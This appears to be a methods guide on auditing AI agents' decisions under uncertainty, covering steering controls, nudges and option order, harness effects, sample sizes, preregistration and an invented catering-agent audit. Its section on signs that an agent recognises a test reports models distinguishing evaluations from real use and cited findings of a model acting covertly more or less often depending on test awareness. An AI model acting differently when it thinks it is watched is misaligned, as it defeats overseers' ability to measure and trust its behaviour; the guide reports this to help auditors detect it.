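Steering may produce behaviour that never occurs in normal operation, which is a serious objection to the method. A model steered hard towards fear may refuse every gamble even if nothing like fear affects its ordinary choices. Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that this happens on 30% to 50% of inputs with the standard recipe. On three of the four tasks tested, the steering direction had the wrong sign in most layers.

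*VERS* (2026) made a small edit to a model's activations to make it doubt its reasoning. The share of next paragraphs that began with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, compared with 6.5% after a random change of the same size. This shows that not every disturbance of that size has the same effect, but the model might still never enter the doubtful state without the edit.

Removing a signal gives better evidence than adding one, because removal can only change the choice if the signal was there. Lee and colleagues removed their direction and bets fell, which showed that the direction had contributed to bets in ordinary play. But removal can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, so it needs a random control too.

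The tester can also keep the signal within its normal range. Suppose its average strength is 2 when the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain and 3 when it gives 60%. Raising it to 3 while the prompt gives 10% is a fair test, but raising it to 12 isn't. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) develops this idea by steering along the curved region that natural activations occupy instead of in a straight line, and by measuring how far the outputs differ from plausible ones.

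To test the role of anticipated regret, the tester can replace the signal's values with values from the agent's other runs. Suppose an agent gambles in 50% of runs when the prompt says it won't see the result of the rejected option and in 60% when the prompt says it will. The tester runs the first prompt with the signal's value from the second. If the agent now gambles in 57% of runs, but in 51% after a random replacement of the same size, the signal accounts for about 6 points of the 10-point difference. If the two prompts produce the same choices without any replacement, there is no effect of anticipated regret to explain, and any effect that appears under steering comes from the steering.

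## Running the audit and reading its results

A tester who runs all of these tests on one agent should read the results in this order: predictions, choices, announced feedback, then known outcomes. Each result affects what the tester can learn from the next one.

If the prediction test found that an agent put the chance of rain at 22% when it was 40%, the agent's decision to go without a marquee may reflect a bad forecast rather than recklessness. The tester can still run the remaining tests, but should put the correct probabilities in the prompt so that bad forecasts can't distort the results.

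The choice tests come before the feedback test because an agent that takes the certain sum whatever the prize can't show an effect of announced feedback. The test with known outcomes comes last because the tester first needs to know what the agent would choose without them. An agent that changes tools after a failure may also have misread the tools' records from the start.

This order is for interpreting the results. Every answer comes from a fresh session, so the tests can run at the same time if the tester includes versions with and without the correct probabilities.

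### Problems the model already knows

A model may answer a textbook gamble from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated that six models had memorised 72.5% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely published exam benchmark. Rewording questions lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in some subjects.

Familiar style can look like memory, though. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which models had to pick a published text out from altered copies of it. The model Jev-1.14 picked it 28.6% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing. But it picked the original 30.6% of the time when the texts had never been published, so its choices reflected the style of the originals.

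The control is to write new scenarios with the same odds and amounts as the textbook problem and run them alongside it. If the agent takes the certain sum in 90% of runs on the textbook version but in about 55% on each of several new ones, the 55% is the better guide to its behaviour at work. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, published its design but kept its questions private. An auditor can do the same, so that others can check the method without the scenarios ending up in training data.

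### Option order and nudges

The order of the options matters most when the options are nearly equal. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, in which they chose between two products in a simulated online shop. Some pairs differed in price and customer rating. Others had the same ratings, or the same ratings and prices. The researchers also added nudges, which are cues that steer a choice without removing any option, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table gives the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points.

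| Model | Cue | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Viewed first | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Viewed first | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | Viewed first | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nudge | +31.2 | +36.8 | +55.8 |
| GPT-5 | Nudge | +13.4 | +21.7 | +53.3 |

Among 30 people who chose between the ordinary pairs, viewing a product first made a 4-point difference and a nudge made a 9.9-point difference. The researchers didn't test people on the matched pairs, so the largest effects in the table have no human comparison. Some of the nudges also carry information. For example, it is sensible to choose a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" product over an otherwise equal one.

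The feedback test looks for the prize at which an agent is evenly split, so an order effect like Gemini 2.5 Pro's can distort it. A tester who always lists the gamble second could mistake that 47-point effect for a taste for risk. Each option should therefore appear first in half of the runs, and the report should give the choice rates for both orders, because an average of 50% could come from an agent that always picks the first option.

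For nudges, the tester has to put the cue on the better option in half of the runs and on the worse one in the other half. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which players pay to uncover the contents of baskets of prizes and then choose one basket. Some rounds offered a default basket. In the published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), people accepted the default about 88% of the time and several of the 14 models did so 99% to 100% of the time, according to *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026).

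The default was the basket with the most prizes, so always accepting it isn't necessarily blind obedience. In the earlier version of the study, three models that always accepted the default earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people. Accepting the default therefore doesn't, on its own, show whether a model follows any cue or has recognised a good offer.

The highlighting test is more informative. It made one randomly chosen kind of prize cheaper to uncover. When the highlighted prize was a poor place to look, people still followed the highlight 57% of the time, and most models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Newer reasoning models sometimes resisted the highlight about as well as people, but not consistently, and they used much more computation.

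At work, similar cues include a pre-ticked box on a booking form or a supplier's "recommended" label. The audit should include these cues if the agent will meet them in use and leave them out otherwise.

### Wording and roles

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They fitted one formula to a model's choices in some versions and a second formula to its choices in another version, then measured the distance between the two formulas' predictions for that other version. The distance ranges from 0, when the predictions are the same, to 1.

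Across four models, the average distance was 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for games about trust or sharing money. Formulas fitted to different samples would differ a little even if wording had no effect, so these figures slightly overstate its influence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance across all seven games from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased it in two of them. Since neither a single wording nor a request for reasoning is reliable, the control is to use many scenarios and report how much the results vary between them.

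A sentence about the user can override the rest of the prompt. In the shopping study by Cherep and colleagues, one-line profiles such as "The user is on a tight budget" sharply changed what models chose. When the profile said the user valued expert recommendations, models chose the recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. An agent told that the host "hates surprises" may similarly book a marquee at any price. It is safer to state the preference as an amount the host would pay, such as £100 on top of the £400 for the hall.

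Prompts can also lead a model to imitate a person. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aher and colleagues in which models with suitable personas reproduced many results from psychology experiments. An audit with a prompt that begins "You are a participant in a study" may therefore measure what the model has learned about participants. Telling the agent to be rational isn't neutral either. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in strategic games and found that identical "rationality" instructions had opposite effects on different model families. The main audit should use the agent's exact deployment instructions, and any added role should be tested as a separate condition.

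### Signs that the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would in real use, or it may take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it has concluded that no real money is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and since newer models are now available, a current agent may do better.

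These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't measure whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts differently when it does. The evidence on the second point conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

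No control removes this problem, but three checks help to gauge its size.

- The tester can mix audit transcripts with real logs from the same agent and ask the model, in separate sessions, which are tests. The logs should come from the same model family, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affects how test-like it seems. It takes several questions. GPT-5.4 rarely classed transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive for the request, but usually did so when asked about its origin.
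- The tester can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", as well as mentions of a sandbox. Silence proves little, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.
- In half of the runs, the prompt can truthfully state that the session is a test. If this changes the choices, the results depend on what the agent believes about its situation. If it doesn't, either the belief has no effect or the agent already held it in the other half.

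### The surrounding software

The harness, the software around the model, can change the results too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. deepseek-v4.1-flash showed no detectable difference between harnesses. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity was 4.08 in a basic harness and 8.48 in OpenAI's Codex. Someone auditing decisions under uncertainty might easily attribute such a change to the model.

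Other studies have found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses with two models on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that researchers need to compare the difference between harnesses with the difference between reruns of the same harness. If two harnesses differ by 6 points and two runs of the same harness differ by 5, changing the harness may have had no effect. The paper also found that the direction of harness effects changed with the model, so a correction measured on one agent can't be applied to another. An auditor should therefore use the deployed harness and run part of the audit twice.

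### How many answers are enough

The figure of about 385 runs per condition for the feedback test, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the 5% level, comes from the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

where n is the number of independent answers per condition, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Another common version of the formula gives 388, so 390 is a convenient target.

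Repeated answers to one scenario aren't independent. If the wording of a scenario makes the gamble look attractive, it does so in every run. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + ρ × (answers per scenario − 1)

Here ρ measures how alike the answers to one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 20 scenarios, 20 answers to each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 400 answers give about as much information as 60 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 74%, but not a rise from 50% to 60%.

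Using the same scenarios in both conditions helps because the differences between scenarios then mostly cancel out. The tester calculates the change in each scenario and treats those changes as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly recommends working with one average per question. The next table assumes that the true effect averages 10 points across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

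| Answers per scenario in each condition | Scenarios needed | Total answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | 393 |
| 5 | 85 | 425 |
| 10 | 47 | 470 |
| 20 | 28 | 560 |
| 50 | 16 | 800 |

Writing good scenarios takes work and collecting repeated answers takes little, so 50 scenarios with 10 answers each is a reasonable compromise. *GYROval* also cites 50 groups as the usual minimum for grouped data, since the standard formulas understate uncertainty when there are fewer.

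A report of a result that isn't significant should include the smallest effect the audit could have detected. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) found that a change of wording raised one model's score by 27.6 points, but the smallest effect that part of the study could reliably detect was 34.9 points. The researchers concluded that they could neither demonstrate nor rule out an effect of that size.

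With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The software described in *evalci* (2026) can reduce this risk with Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the five p-values to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125 and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

### Registering the analysis in advance

A tester who tries ten prompts and reports the one with the clearest effect will find effects that don't exist. Registration prevents this by fixing the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a public, dated record before data collection begins.

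Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in factors such as model, system prompt, question content and outlier treatment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing a version. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, which are less of a concern when auditing a single agent.

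Researchers using Vaccaro's template record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the main measure, the statistical test, the rule for invalid answers and how many prompts they tried beforehand. The economist John Horton and colleagues have objected that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try hundreds of versions. Rerunning the published version doesn't solve this, because someone may have selected that version for its result.

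The rule for counting invalid answers can change a conclusion by itself. If 40 of 100 runs take the gamble, 40 take the certain sum and 20 give no usable answer, the gambling rate is 50% without the invalid runs and 40% with them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a rule that counted any answer its software couldn't read as wrong and kept it in the total. A choice test may have no wrong answer, so the tester should register one of the two rates as the main one and report both.

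A tester can still adjust prompts to a model before registering the experiment. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose running the registered experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. In two labelling tasks, they deliberately chose settings that produced false results on existing models, and in about 73% of cases the false result didn't appear with the next model. After they registered their own study, six of the seven settings that had produced false results with the previous model didn't do so with the new one.

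An auditor who has to test a particular agent can't wait for the next one. Instead, the auditor can develop the prompts on a different model, register them, and only then run them on the agent being tested.

### A complete audit of an invented agent

All the figures in this example are invented. A catering company uses an agent to plan outdoor lunches. The agent reads weather data, books marquees and keeps notes from one event to the next. The company wants the lowest average cost, so the tester will grade the agent's choices by expected value. The tester will count any weather data the agent can open with one click as available to it.

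The tester writes 50 new scenarios, develops the prompts on another model and registers the plan. The tester then runs each scenario 10 times per condition in the company's own harness, balancing the order of the options. Holm's correction will be applied to the four main comparisons named in the plan.

**Predictions.** When the prompt states the chance of rain, the agent repeats it almost exactly. When it has to estimate the chance from pressure readings, its answers are 14 percentage points too low on average. If the true chance is 36%, it might say 22% and go without a marquee, which would cost the company £144 on average instead of £120.

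**Choices.** When the prompt gives the chance of rain, the agent starts booking a £40 marquee at 11%, a £120 marquee at 32% and a £240 marquee at 58%, close to the correct thresholds of 10%, 30% and 60%. When the prompt gives pressure readings instead, 94% of the agent's choices fit the forecast it gave in a separate session. The agent therefore uses its forecasts, and its bad decisions come from errors in them. From here on, the tester puts the probabilities in the prompt.

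The tester also checks whether the agent gives less weight to costs that arrive later. Before staking a marquee, the agent can pay £10 to find out whether there is a pipe under the lawn. There is a 5% chance of hitting one, which would cost £2,000. The expected loss is £100, so the check is worth buying whether the bill would arrive the same day or a year later. The agent buys it in 94% of runs with a same-day bill and 91% of runs with a bill a year later.

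**Announced feedback.** A supplier offers either a guaranteed rebate of £50 or an even chance of £120. The tester set the prize at £120 under a registered rule, because the agent chose each option about equally often at that amount in the choice tests. The agent gambles in 47% of runs when it won't learn how a declined gamble would have turned out, and in 50% when it will.

**Known outcomes.** The agent reads about a previous lunch that it held without a marquee when the forecast gave a 10% chance of rain. The lunch stayed dry in half of the runs and was rained on in the other half. The agent is also told that rain has followed 31 of this forecaster's last 300 forecasts of 10%, so the result of that lunch was luck. The agent then plans a lunch with a 20% chance of rain, where going without a marquee is £40 cheaper on average. It books a marquee in 8% of runs after the dry lunch and in 27%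 after the wet one.

| Measure (invented figures) | Result | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in forecasts from pressure readings | −14 points | −18 to −10 | Forecasts too low |
| Choices that fit the agent's own forecast | 94% | 91% to 97% | Forecasts guide choices |
| Buying the check, bill in a year against same day | −3 points | −7 to +1 | No clear sign of a short horizon |
| Gambling, result shown against hidden | +3 points | −4 to +10 | Inconclusive |
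| Booking, after a wet lunch against a dry one | +19 points | +13 to +25 | Overreacts to luck |

The feedback result doesn't rule out anticipated regret in the agent, because the interval includes an effect of 6 points, the size of the rise among people in the Pittsburgh lottery experiment. The tester would need more scenarios to settle the question.

The reaction to luck costs the company about £7.60 for each lunch that follows a wet one (19% of £40). To find out how it arises, the tester asks for a forecast after each version of the previous lunch. The agent gives about 20% both times, so the wet lunch changed its choice but not its forecast. The tester then replaces the agent's notes with an irrelevant note, and the 19-point difference falls to 5. Replacing the notes wasn't in the registered plan, so the tester labels that test exploratory in the report and repeats it on new scenarios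 before recommending a change to the notes.

The controls show no serious problem. Listing the marquee first instead of second changes the booking rate by 3 points, and a full rerun of the last test gives a difference of 18 points instead of 19. In runs where the prompt states that the session is a test, the difference is 17 points.

### Matching patterns to diagnoses

| Pattern | Diagnosis | Check before accepting it |
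|---|---|---|
| Forecasts miss the reference probability, but choices fit the forecasts | Poor forecasts | Put the correct probability in the prompt. The choices should improve. |
| Forecasts are accurate, but choices don't change with the probability | Good forecasts ignored | State every cost. The agent may be assuming a very high or low one. |
| Losses on the same day change the choice, but equal losses later don't | Short horizon | State that nobody can repair the damage in the meantime. |
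| Choices change when the agent expects to see the rejected option's result, but not when the software saves it unseen | Sensitivity to announced feedback | Use two gambles. The choice should shift towards whichever one the tester always reveals. |
| Choices differ after good and bad luck, although the odds are the same | Sensitivity to luck | Rule out a lasting change in the prompt, and run the task without the agent's notes. |

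An agent can have more than one of these problems. The agent in the invented example has two, poor forecasts and sensitivity to luck. Some problems are easy to confuse with each other. If the agent's forecast had risen from 20% to 35% after the wet lunch, booking a marquee would have been the right choice given that forecast. The fix would then be to correct how the agent updates its forecasts, and changing how it chooses would not help.

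An agent that ignores good forecasts can also seem unaffected by luck, because it books the same way whatever happens. This is another reason to read the choice test results first.

### What the audit report must state

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example of how a missing detail can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell how much of it is due to the model. An audit report should therefore include:

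- the exact model version, harness, instructions, tools and settings, and the dates of the runs
- the decision rule, the person or company whose interests it represents, and the information that counted as available to the agent
- the registered plan, the number of prompts tried before it, and every departure from it
- the number of scenarios, answers per scenario and invalid answers
- an interval for every result, and the smallest effect that each test could have detected
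- the results of the controls, including the agent's score at recognising the audit's transcripts as tests, which Li and colleagues recommend publishing beside any safety result

The report should also specify whether an interval covers only the scenarios in the audit or all scenarios of that kind. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that estimate performance beyond the items tested, and it demonstrated them on 22 language models. The catering company needs the second kind of interval, which covers lunches the tester never wrote about and is usually wider.

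### From one setting to another

An audit predicts behaviour best in settings that closely resemble its own. Dong and colleagues found that choices between lotteries carried over well to new wordings, while choices about trust and sharing did not. An audit may therefore be more reliable for an agent that weighs costs and probabilities than for one that negotiates with suppliers or divides a budget between teams. The study changed only the wording, not the payoffs, task or software, so moving an agent to a different job will probably affect its behaviour more.

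Za and colleagues calibrated a method on 5 to 10 strategic game scenarios and used it to predict a model's choices in other scenarios. The predictions explained 51% of the variation in those choices on average, and up to 70%. This is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but about half of the variation remains unexplained, even though the games were all similar.

A company that wants to move an agent to a new job can measure directly how much accuracy the audit loses there. Suppose the caterer plans to use the same agent to buy ingredients. The tester would first use the audit to predict how often the agent will over-order after a week when stock ran out by chance, then run about ten buying scenarios and compare the results with the prediction. If the audit predicts that over-ordering will rise by 19 points and it rises by only 2 in the buying scenarios, the company needs a new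 audit for that job.
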